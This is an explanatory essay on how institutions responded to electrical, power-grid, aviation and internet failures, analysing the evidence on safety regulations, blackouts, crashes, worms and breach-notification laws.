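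Electricity normally flows to an appliance through one wire and back through another, so the two currents are equal. If 8 amps flow to a hairdryer but 0.03 of an amp escapes through the user's wet hand and body into the ground, only 7.97 amps return. Both wires run through a ring-shaped sensor in which equal currents cancel out. A difference of about 0.005 of an amp is enough to trip a switch that cuts off the power within a fraction of a second.

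The US National Electrical Code required ground-fault circuit interrupters (GFCIs) for outdoor sockets in 1971, bathrooms in 1975, sockets near the kitchen sink in 1987 and laundry areas in 2014, according to ESFI, an electrical-safety foundation. Like car standards, these rules mostly exempt what has already been built. Half of American homes predate the device, and as many as 43 million may still lack one.

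The Electrical Safety Foundation International (ESFI) reports 1,224 electrocutions in the United States in 1975. *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023) reports 281 in 2020. Allowing for population growth, the risk fell by about 85%. NEMA (2022), the electrical manufacturers' trade association, attributes much of this decline to ground-fault circuit interrupters (GFCIs), and ESFI claims that deaths involving consumer products have fallen by 95% since GFCIs were introduced.

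The 95% figure is misleading because the method of counting deaths changed. *2004 Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* (Hnatov, 2009) explains that the commission's staff gained access to nearly all the relevant death certificates and stopped assuming that any electrocution at a home or farm involved a consumer product. These changes alone reduced their estimate for 2002 from 180 deaths to 60.

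The old method still allows a rough test of the effect of household GFCIs from 1975 to 2002. Deaths it attributed to consumer products, which these devices should reduce most, fell 68%, from 562 to 180. All other electrocutions, many of them at work or from power lines, fell 62%, from 662 to 252. Household GFCIs could have prevented few of those, so much of the decline probably had other causes, such as better-insulated tools, workplace rules and better resuscitation. The comparison is crude, because the old method evidently put many deaths in the wrong group and building sites adopted GFCIs too. The long-run figures can't separate the effect of the code from that of other safety improvements, though they don't show that GFCIs are useless.

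The decline also hasn't continued everywhere. Hanway and colleagues found that electrocution deaths involving consumer products rose from about 60 a year in the mid-2010s to about 100 in 2018–2020. A third of the reports from those three years mentioned fractal wood burning, a craft in which people burn patterns into wood with high voltage, often using parts from a microwave oven. A GFCI in the wall gives little protection because the oven's transformer feeds a separate circuit.

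### How one failure causes the next

Utilities connected their networks so that one with spare power could supply another, but the connections also allowed failures to spread. Suppose four lines each carry 80 units of power into a city, and each can safely carry 100. If one fails, its load shifts at once to the other three, which now carry about 107 each. They heat up and sag, and a relay, an automatic switch that protects equipment, disconnects one of them. The last two now carry 160 each and are soon disconnected too. The relays have protected the lines from damage, but the city has lost power. If the lines had started at 70, the loss of one would have left the others at about 93, within their safe limit. Operators therefore try to keep enough spare capacity to withstand the loss of any single large component.

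Power stations can extend the cascade of failures. The generators in a network turn in step, and when demand exceeds supply they slow down. If they slow too much, relays disconnect them to protect the turbines, which makes the shortage worse. Operators try to prevent this by cutting off some customers early, which they call load shedding.

On 9 November 1965, a relay in Ontario disconnected one of five power lines running north from Niagara because it was set too low for the load the line now carried. The other four lines overloaded within seconds, and the power they had carried surged into New York State. About 30 million people lost electricity, some for thirteen hours. In 1968 the industry responded by founding what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose standards were voluntary.

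NERC's standards were still voluntary on 14 August 2003, when a failed alarm system left operators at an Ohio utility unaware that lines were sagging into trees the company had not trimmed. The lines failed, and the outages spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Investigators found that the utility had broken several of the standards, and their first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory. Congress did so in 2005, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) made the first of them enforceable in June 2007, more than 41 years after the 1965 blackout. It is hard to say how much this has helped. The region went 38 years between its two largest blackouts under voluntary standards, so a decade or two without another is weak evidence that compulsory standards work better.

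### Texas, 2011 and 2021

Mandatory standards cover only the dangers they name, and in 2011 none required power stations to prepare for cold. That February, freezing weather disabled generators across the Southwest, and operators in Texas had to impose blackouts for more than seven hours. FERC (2011) reported that a very similar failure had occurred in Texas in 1989 and that its lessons had not been applied.

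FERC and NERC then made 26 recommendations for the electricity industry. They advised plant owners to maintain insulation and the heating cables that keep pipes from freezing, put up windbreaks, train staff each year, and work out how cold each plant could get before it failed. They also advised network companies to identify the gas facilities that needed electricity, so that operators would not cut power to them and interrupt the fuel supply to power stations.

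These remained recommendations. The Texas regulator proposed changes to its rules, but according to The Flaw's *The Blind Eye Blizzard*, it never turned the advice into adequate requirements. A near miss in January 2018 led federal investigators to suggest a mandatory standard the following year. FERC approved one in August 2021, six months after the blizzard that blacked out much of Texas (S&P Global, 2021).

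The cold of February 2021 was also forecast. A meteorologist at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, began warning colleagues on 28 January, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). In the early hours of 15 February, the grid's frequency fell so low that operators had nine minutes to raise it before relays disconnected another 17,000 megawatts of generation, which could have blacked out the whole network. They raised it by cutting power to customers, but the shortage lasted for days, and at the worst point they had cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand. The Texas grid has few links to its neighbours and could import little more than 1,000 megawatts, while the Midwestern grid operator imported nearly 13,000 from states further east.

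More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days. At least 210 people died, mostly in connection with the outages, from causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Some of the load shedding cut power to gas facilities that supplied generators, a mistake that the 2011 review of gas facilities should have prevented. FERC (2021) estimated that protecting four types of component from ice and cold could have reduced the generator outages in ERCOT's area by 67%.

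FERC's chairman slightly overstated the problem in saying that the 2011 recommendations "were not acted on" (Community Impact, 2021). Only 7% of ERCOT's generating units lacked a winter plan, and ERCOT followed advice from 2011 when it told units in advance to pre-warm. But the plans often failed. Across the whole region, 81% of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures within the unit's stated design limits. The weather was much colder than in 2011, but Houston had recorded lower temperatures in 1989.

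Texas then made winter preparation compulsory, with fines of up to $1 million a day. According to T&D World's *Texas' Big Freeze*, the new rules drew on best practices that experts had set out in 2011 and 2012.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

Excess voltage, an unfamiliar cause of blackouts, cut off power to nearly 60 million people in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Voltage is like the pressure in a water pipe, and it tends to rise when lines carry little power. Generators and special coils can lower it by absorbing reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that does no useful work but affects voltage.

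Shortly after noon, power began to oscillate across the network. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and connecting more lines, which left the lines lightly loaded. Voltage then rose quickly. A transformer near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. This cut off 355 megawatts of generation from plants that had been holding voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further. At 12:33:16 another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and a second later 928 more across several provinces. Frequency fell, the links to France and Morocco disconnected, and by 12:33:30 the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal had lost power. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when generation falls short, could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Crews had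 restored almost all of Spain's supply by four the next morning.

The panel that investigated the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal found no single cause. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Conventional plants that were supposed to control voltage did not always do enough. Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, adds that the rules required these conventional plants to meet their targets in only 75% of hourly samples, and that nobody had ever devised the penalties for missing them. Portugal already sent its renewable plants voltage instructions in real time, and none of its generators tripped during the Spanish overvoltage. It still lost power because its grid was connected to Spain's.

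Sources disagree about whether anyone had foreseen this. ENTSO-E calls it the first blackout of its kind, and the parent company of Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, told shareholders that it was unpredictable, according to pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026). But UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) argues that the conditions "should not have been unexpected". Red Eléctrica had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewables and was waiting for regulators to approve a new rule. Morão says the revision had been pending for four years.

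A more immediate sign came on 31 January, when control-room staff discussed a "very strong oscillation" on a call, according to Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026). Rouco, Echavarren and Lobato's *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025* (2026) treats that day as an early warning, but shows that monitoring the voltage is not enough to detect the instability and proposes measuring how fast the voltage changes. Engineers had therefore recognised the weakness, though there is little sign that anyone expected it to black out two countries in about half a minute.

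### Learning from rare failures

A laboratory can reproduce a shock or a house fire, but nobody can black out a country to test a standard. Blackouts, like dam failures and nuclear accidents, do much of their harm in a few rare disasters, so yearly death counts are a poor guide to the danger. The Texas freeze killed at least 210 people in one month, compared with the 281 who died of electric shock in the whole United States in 2020. Blackouts can also be difficult to reconstruct afterwards. The owners of some generators had no fault recordings, so investigators of the Iberian blackout could not determine why those generators had disconnected, according to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026).

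The incentives are also worse. An insurer who demanded better wiring saved money on claims, but a power station that freezes bears only a small part of the cost of the resulting blackout. The Texas blackout cost an estimated $80–130 billion. Precautions also cost money every year. Morão reports that Spain's bill for adjusting power-station schedules to keep the grid within its limits rose from €240 million in 2019 to €1.2 billion in 2024, and that critics accused the operator of being too cautious. The evening before Spain's blackout, a plant that was due to help control voltage became unavailable, and the operator chose not to replace it.

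After the blackout, the cost mattered less. Spanish regulators approved the voltage rule 45 days later, on 12 June 2025. Red Eléctrica has also run the grid more cautiously, which had cost €711 million by the end of April 2026, pv magazine reports.

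## How did flying become safe, and were warnings heeded?

Plane crashes, like blackouts, do most of their harm in a few sudden events, but aviation has learned from its failures far better than the electricity industry has. It has learned mostly after fatal crashes, though, and has been worse at acting on warning signs such as near misses.

### How aviation learns from a crash

Accident investigators look for causes rather than assign blame. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, describes the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which she chairs, as an independent agency that must establish the probable cause of every American civil aviation accident. The board can only recommend changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to order them. The board's independence matters because the FAA approves aircraft designs and runs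 air traffic control, so investigators may find that the FAA itself helped cause an accident.

Crash investigators get much of their evidence from two crash-resistant recorders. One stores measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, and the other records cockpit sound. Investigators can often use these recordings to reconstruct what the aircraft did and what the crew thought was happening, even when everyone on board has died.

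Regulators apply the lessons through certification. Before a new aircraft type can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show that the design meets safety standards. If a dangerous fault appears later, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders every operator of that type to inspect it, repair it or stop flying it. An airline cannot legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply, whereas a car owner can ignore a recall letter.

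### Comet, Grand Canyon and TWA 514

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba, killing 35 people. The British airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets while engineers looked for the cause. They didn't find it, but modified the aircraft to address every cause they thought plausible, and flights resumed in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the government withdrew the type's permission to fly.

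Engineers at Farnborough, the British government's aircraft research centre, then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water and pumped more water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of each flight. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin could split without exploding and destroying the evidence. It split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, counting those it had already made in service. Repeated stretching had cracked the metal near the corner of an opening, and wreckage from the sea off Elba showed the same kind of damage. Afterwards, manufacturers tested whole airframes for metal fatigue and designed them so that a crack would not run through the cabin. The Comets had carried no recorders, and the inquiry prompted the Australian scientist David Warren to propose one for the cockpit.

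On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to see and avoid other aircraft. Two more collisions, between airliners and military jets, followed in the spring of 1958. That August Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which created the FAA and gave it authority over the airspace that civil and military aircraft shared.

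The third crash exposed a gap in how airlines shared warnings. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a ridge in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing 92. The crew had understood "cleared for the approach" to mean they could descend at once, while the controller expected them to stay high enough to clear the terrain. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

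The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in April 1976. Its analysts remove identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

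### How much safer flying became

In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured the long-run improvement in commercial air safety by counting passenger deaths per boarding. Most of the danger comes during take-off and landing, so counting deaths per mile would make flying look safer whenever flights grew longer.

| Period | Passenger boardings worldwide for each death |
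|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk has roughly halved every decade, and Fortune (2025) notes that the yearly rate of improvement did not slow as flying became safer. The risk fell by about 7% a year between the midpoints of the first and last periods. American road deaths per mile have fallen by only 2% to 3% a year since 1960, though the measures differ.

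Airline accidents killed 394 people on board in 2025, about twice the five-year average of 198, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. It counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights. Two crashes, of an Air India jet and of a regional jet in Washington, accounted for 77% of the deaths. Fatal accidents have still become rarer, from an average of one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–25.

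It is harder to say how much of this improvement institutions caused. Jet engines proved more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, and airlines would have wanted them even without regulation. But regulators required devices that warn pilots of terrain and other aircraft, which address two of the causes of death described above. Differences between regions also suggest that institutions matter, since airlines everywhere buy similar aircraft from a few manufacturers. African carriers had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 0.16 for carriers in North Asia. African states had also completed only 19% of their investigation reports from 2019–23 as international rules require, compared with 63% worldwide. However, African airlines fly more turboprops, often from poorer airports, so oversight can explain only part of the difference. Airlines that pass IATA's safety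 audit also have fewer accidents, though careful airlines may be more likely to seek an audit.

### The DC-10's cargo door

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off over Windsor, Ontario. The door opened outwards, so its latches had to hold it against the pressure inside. A baggage handler had forced the handle shut although the latches had not fully closed. When the hold lost pressure, the air in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down onto the cables that worked the tail controls. The captain, who had practised steering with the engines, landed the plane, and all 67 people aboard survived.

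Within a month, American investigators recommended a door lock that could not appear closed when it wasn't, and vents to relieve the pressure on the floor. Engineers at the FAA wanted to mandate the repair with a directive, but the agency's head agreed with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to leave it to service bulletins, which lacked the force of law. An engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that had built the fuselage, wrote to his superiors that more doors would come open and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. They did not pass on his warning, partly because they feared Convair would have to pay for the changes.

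On 3 March 1974 the same type of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 that had just left Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control and all 346 people aboard died. The manufacturer's records showed that workers had modified the door before delivery, but they had never fitted an essential part. The French inquiry concluded that the Windsor incident had revealed the danger but had not led to an effective correction. The FAA then made changes to the door compulsory, and in 1975 it ordered manufacturers to protect the floors of wide-body aircraft against a sudden loss of pressure.

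Windsor was an unusually clear warning because the aircraft survived for investigators to examine, and they identified both weaknesses. The FAA could legally have ordered the repair twenty-one months before the Paris crash but chose not to.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and most pilots did not know the software existed. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do and told the crew to cut power to the motor that moved the horizontal tail. After landing, the captain reported several warning lights but not that the crew had cut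 power to the motor. The next day, MCAS activated more than twenty times on the same aircraft, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

In an emergency directive nine days after the crash, the FAA told pilots to use an existing procedure if the tail moved unexpectedly. The directive did not mention MCAS because an FAA manager had removed the name from the draft. The agency later explained that an unfamiliar term might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, objected that an MCAS failure gave pilots different cues from the fault the procedure was written for, and criticised the FAA for not requiring training. Her objection is stronger than the agency's defence, because pilots could have learned the name on the ground.

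In December 2018 the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The estimate became public a year later. Over 30 to 45 years, it would mean one fatal crash every two or three years, in a fleet that Boeing expected to number thousands. But only a few hundred of the planes were flying at the time, and a Boeing official had told American Airlines pilots that the software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The risk before the fix could therefore look small.

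But one MAX had crashed within seventeen months of the type's first passenger flight, when the fleet was much smaller. One crash is weak evidence for a rate, but it suggested a higher risk than the estimate did. Continuing to fly made sense only if pilots who had read the directive would handle a failure that Lion Air's crew had not. Boeing had reason to doubt that they would, because in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, with a result he called catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react to such a fault in four seconds. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

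The FAA let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew used the cut-out switches but could not move the tail by hand, and after they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after regulators in China and Europe had done so, and kept it grounded for twenty months.

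Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* records that Republicans on the committee called it partisan. This is a reason for caution about the report's harsher judgements of motive, but the sequence of the crashes, the directive and the risk estimate rests on dated documents.

### The collision over the Potomac

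On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001.

The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path that ran along the river and crossed the approach to one of the runways. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculates that a helicopter at the route's 200-foot altitude limit over the eastern bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on a normal descent. The FAA had not designed such routes to keep helicopters away from jets. Controllers relied heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other, the method that had failed over the Grand Canyon. That night the helicopter was flying above the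 limit, and its instructor pilot twice reported the jet in sight without having positively identified it.

Between October 2021 and December 2024, radar had recorded 15,214 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and a commercial plane came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. That was about one for every 62 commercial flights to or from the airport. The number overstates the danger, because many of these pilots may have been watching each other with a controller's approval. But on 85 occasions, about two a month, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

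No organisation used these position data to track the risk of a collision at the airport. The FAA had software that flagged risky encounters, but its reviewers looked mainly for broken rules. The software produced 874 reports for the area over three years, and the reviewers classified none as a near collision. The airlines could not see those data, and the Army neither asked for FAA data nor collected its own from its helicopters. A more familiar indicator was reassuring, because planes near the airport received only 13.9 automatic instructions to avoid other aircraft for every 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the system suppresses these instructions when a descending plane is below 900 feet, so it gave none where Route 4 met the approach.

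The tower's controllers saw the danger. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, a group of them proposed moving the helicopter route away from the runway's approach. Members recalled proposing this more than once, and one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no record of the requests or the replies. The group later asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the site of the eventual collision. The chart office refused because its specifications used the term only for movements on the ground. Price (2026) adds in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues.

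The FAA published the helicopter chart in 1986 in response to a near miss. Controllers had cleared a jet and a helicopter to take off from the same airport at about the same time, and investigators recommended publishing the local helicopter routes. The chart made helicopters' paths more predictable but did not separate them from landing planes, and the FAA could not show that it had carried out the annual reviews its own rules required.

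Just over six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport. But on 1 May 2025 another Army helicopter came within 0.4 miles and 200 feet of an airliner near the airport, according to FOX 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*, and a controller sent the airliner around for another approach.

### When warnings lead to action

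Several features of aviation make it easier to learn from accidents. Failures happen often enough for investigators to compare them, and airlines fly many copies of each design, so one repair can protect a whole fleet. An accident usually kills a few hundred people at most and leaves the industry, the regulator and the investigators able to respond. (Deliberate attacks, such as those of September 2001 and aerial bombing, can kill many more.) Wreckage and recorders usually reveal the cause. Manufacturers and airlines also lose money when their aircraft crash. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) puts Boeing's losses from the MAX in the billions of dollars.

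The DC-10 and the MAX had most of these advantages. Investigators could explain the failures, and the repairs would have applied to every aircraft of the type. But the authorities did not have a series of similar events. With only one serious failure of each aircraft in service, they could blame the baggage handler at Detroit or the Lion Air pilots and treat the design as sound. Aircraft had thousands of close encounters over the Potomac, but these may have had the opposite effect from a series of crashes, because each one ended safely and controllers came to treat them as routine.

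Financial incentives to act were also weaker before the crashes than after. A near miss costs a manufacturer little, while a compulsory repair costs money immediately and alerts customers to a fault. McDonnell Douglas was competing with Lockheed to sell wide-body jets, and the MAX was Boeing's best-selling aircraft. In Washington, the power to move the helicopter route belonged to the FAA, not a company. The FAA could not lose customers to a safer rival, and it was being asked to admit that its own chart was dangerous.

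The investigators' independence could not make up for this, because they could not give orders. For years the NTSB had urged the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate.

We can't tell from these three cases how often people in aviation ignore warnings, because a warning that people heed leaves no crash to investigate. In July 2017, for example, an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a taxiway at San Francisco where four airliners were waiting with about a thousand people aboard. Nobody died, but within weeks the FAA stopped clearing pilots for visual approaches there at night when the neighbouring runway was closed.

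## How have institutions responded to harms on the internet?

Like aircraft of the same model, copies of a program share the same flaws, so one correction can protect them all. Software corrections can also reach every copy within hours. But a single attack can work on every copy too, and a correction protects only those who install it. Security engineers have worked on these problems since 1988, with considerable success. Online fraud has been much harder to reduce, and researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does.

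### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Cornell graduate student Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. At the time, the internet linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and laboratories. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* cites estimates that the worm infected 3,000 to 6,000 of them.

The worm got into computers through ordinary carelessness. A common mail program had a debugging option that let an outsider send it commands instead of a message, and many sites had left the option on. Another program accepted more text than it had room for, and the surplus overwrote memory that controlled what the program did next. The worm also guessed passwords by trying lists of words, which worked for more than half of the passwords at some sites.

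Programmers at Berkeley published temporary defences within twelve hours, and most sites had removed the worm within two days. It did no permanent damage, though a few changes could have made it destructive, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors. Nobody was in charge of security for the whole network. Some sites disconnected to protect themselves, so they missed the instructions for removing the worm.

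Staff at DARPA, the Pentagon agency that had funded the early internet, proposed a team on duty around the clock, Communications of the ACM reports. Twelve days after the worm, Carnegie Mellon University agreed with DARPA to host the team, and on 6 December DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, according to Claims Journal (2015). Its job was to coordinate the response to attacks and get flaws fixed.

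The response team was created five weeks after the first big failure, much faster than the FAA, which Congress took two years to create after the Grand Canyon collision. But a response team could not make programmers more careful or make sites install repairs. GAO found that intruders used a known flaw in two break-ins soon after the worm. In one case the manufacturer had not supplied the repair, and in the other the site had not installed it. Fifteen years after the worm, Spafford wrote that programmers had since produced hundreds of overflowing-text flaws.

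### Microsoft changes its habits

By 2001 far more computers were online, and many ran Microsoft software. That July a worm called Code Red infected about 359,000 machines in less than fourteen hours. In January 2003 another worm, Slammer, reached most of the machines it could infect within ten minutes, far too quickly for any response team to react. Microsoft had published patches for the flaws these worms used, one month before Code Red and six months before Slammer. Later worms followed the patches more quickly. Blaster appeared in August 2003, less than four weeks after the patch for its flaw, and Sasser appeared in 2004, less than three weeks after.

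In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. The company stopped most work on Windows for about two months while its programmers took security training and searched their code for flaws. In October 2003 it began releasing fixes on a set day each month, so that businesses could plan when to test and install them. In August 2004 a free update to Windows XP switched on the firewall, which blocks connections the user has not asked for. The firewall probably did the most to stop worms because, like an airbag, it protected people without their having to do anything.

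Large worms became rarer, but it is hard to say how much Microsoft contributed to this. Home routers, which also block incoming connections, became more common in the same years, and criminals learned that they could make more money from infections that went unnoticed. Large outbreaks still happened. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals and organisations in about 150 countries, two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited.

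Regular updates have drawbacks too. Attackers can compare a program before and after an update, work out which flaw it repairs, and attack computers that haven't installed it yet. Trusted updates also give a supplier access to many computers at once, which is how the NotPetya attack of 2017 began and how CrowdStrike's faulty update of 2024 spread.

### Bounties and encryption

Before a company can repair a flaw in its software, someone has to find it and report it. In the 1990s, companies often ignored or threatened to sue people who reported flaws. Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered rewards for reports, known as bounties, in 1995, and the practice spread after Mozilla adopted it in 2004 and Google in 2010. Microsoft did not do so until 2013. That year the computer scientists Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner calculated that Google had paid about $580,000 over three years for 501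 reports of flaws in its Chrome browser, which compares well with the cost of hiring researchers. Like NASA's programme for pilots, bounties give people a reason to report a danger before anyone gets hurt. They do little for programs that nobody thinks to examine, and some flaws have remained in widely used software for decades.

Encrypting web traffic took much longer than setting up a response team. Netscape introduced a method in the mid-1990s, but most sites used it only for passwords and payments, if at all. In 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free tool that let anyone in a café take over the Facebook account of a stranger on the same wireless network. Facebook and other large sites then began encrypting everything. Smaller sites had less reason to pay for the certificates that encryption required, but in 2015 a non-profit, Let's Encrypt, began giving them away.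 In 2018 Chrome started labelling unencrypted sites "not secure". The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to more than 80% by 2020.

Web encryption, like seat belts, was available for about twenty years before most people used it. No law was needed for encryption, though, because a few browser makers could embarrass the owners of any website that didn't use it. Encryption stops people from reading data on its way to a website, but it doesn't help if a criminal runs the website.

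### Do breach-notification laws work?

Companies that lost their customers' data used to be able to say nothing, even though the customers suffered part of the harm. In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell the people affected, and by 2018 every American state had a similar law. Legislators hoped that customers would protect themselves, for example by blocking new loans in their names, and that companies would improve their security to avoid embarrassment.

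Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%. They used victims' reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009, and compared states with and without a law, as researchers did for seat belts. Suppose reports rise by 10% in states without a law but by only 3% in a state that has just passed one. Reports in that state are then about 6% lower than if they had also risen by 10%, and the method attributes this gap to the law. The comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of anything that affects the whole country at once.

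The estimate is uncertain. Romanosky and colleagues put the reduction at 5.7% in an earlier version of the paper, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. When they measured thefts per person instead of percentage changes, the fall was about 4% and only marginally significant. Stricter laws had no greater effect than weak ones. Romanosky had found no significant effect when he had data only up to 2006, as he explained in a post that the blogger Dissent shared in *Recommended* (2010).

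Two other weaknesses in the data are harder to fix, and both could make the laws look less effective than they were. First, many victims never file a report, and a new law may prompt more of them to do so. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting mentions of identity theft in local newspapers. Second, companies must follow the law of the state where each customer lives, so a company in a state without a law may have improved its security because of its Californian customers.

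However, the 6% fall looks suspiciously large. The researchers describe it as a fall in the thefts that breaches cause, but the FTC's figures also include thefts from stolen wallets and every other source. The researchers put the share of known thefts that came from company breaches at 35% at most. If the laws affected only those thefts, they would have to fall by at least 17% to reduce the total by 6% (0.06 ÷ 0.35). Yet few people acted on the letters telling them about a breach. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. Companies also had limited reason to worry. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, and a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%.

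Later studies disagree about whether breach notification laws work, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled". *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) also found less identity theft in 2005–2010, but no significant change over the whole period to 2019. It found no fall in the number of breaches either, but this is weaker evidence because the laws make companies report breaches they would once have concealed. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared each state with a weighted mixture of others that had followed a similar path. It found that basic laws cut reports of identity theft by 3% to 5%, and that also requiring companies to notify a state regulator cut them by about 10%. Making companies disclose even low-risk breaches seemed to increase reports by 5%.

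Data breach notification laws probably had a small effect in their early years, and a larger one where a regulator received the notice. Even a small effect would be worthwhile, since letters are cheap to send. But notifying people doesn't make a leaked birth date or Social Security number private again.

### Why reported losses are hard to interpret

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses from internet crime at $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26% in a year. In 2001 they were $17.8 million. Fraud accounted for about 85% of the 2025 losses, including $7.2 billion lost to fake cryptocurrency investments. The FBI says that gangs in Southeast Asia run many of these schemes, using trafficked people as forced labour. Reported ransomware losses were only $32 million, but that total excludes lost business, and some victims give no figure.

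Reported losses in 2025 were more than 1,100 times those of 2001, but this does not mean that using the internet became 1,100 times more dangerous. The number of complaints grew about twentyfold, from 49,711 to 1,008,597, and the average loss per complaint grew nearly sixtyfold, from about $360 to $20,699. Only the number of complaints is closely related to the number of victims, and it also depends on how many people have heard of the FBI's complaint centre. The average loss reflects inflation and the amount of money people now keep and move online. In 2001, only about half of American adults used the internet, and few of them could have sent their savings abroad from a phone.

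Road deaths can be measured per mile driven and air deaths per boarding, but internet crime has no agreed equivalent. Dividing by the number of users would help a little, but someone who does all their banking online is exposed in a way that an occasional email user in 2001 was not. A yearly survey asking a random sample of people what they did online and whether they had lost money to internet crime would be a better measure.

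Under-reporting adds to the uncertainty. The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true loss at $148 billion, more than seven times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That estimate builds on the FBI's data, so its matching 26% rise is not independent evidence of a trend.

The losses show that societies have not brought fraud under control. The FBI's Operation Level Up, which tackles cryptocurrency investment scams, has by the bureau's own estimate prevented more than $500 million of losses since 2024, a small amount beside losses of $7.2 billion in a single year. But the figures don't show that security engineers have failed. Patches and encryption may have made computers much harder to break into, and so pushed criminals towards deceiving their owners.

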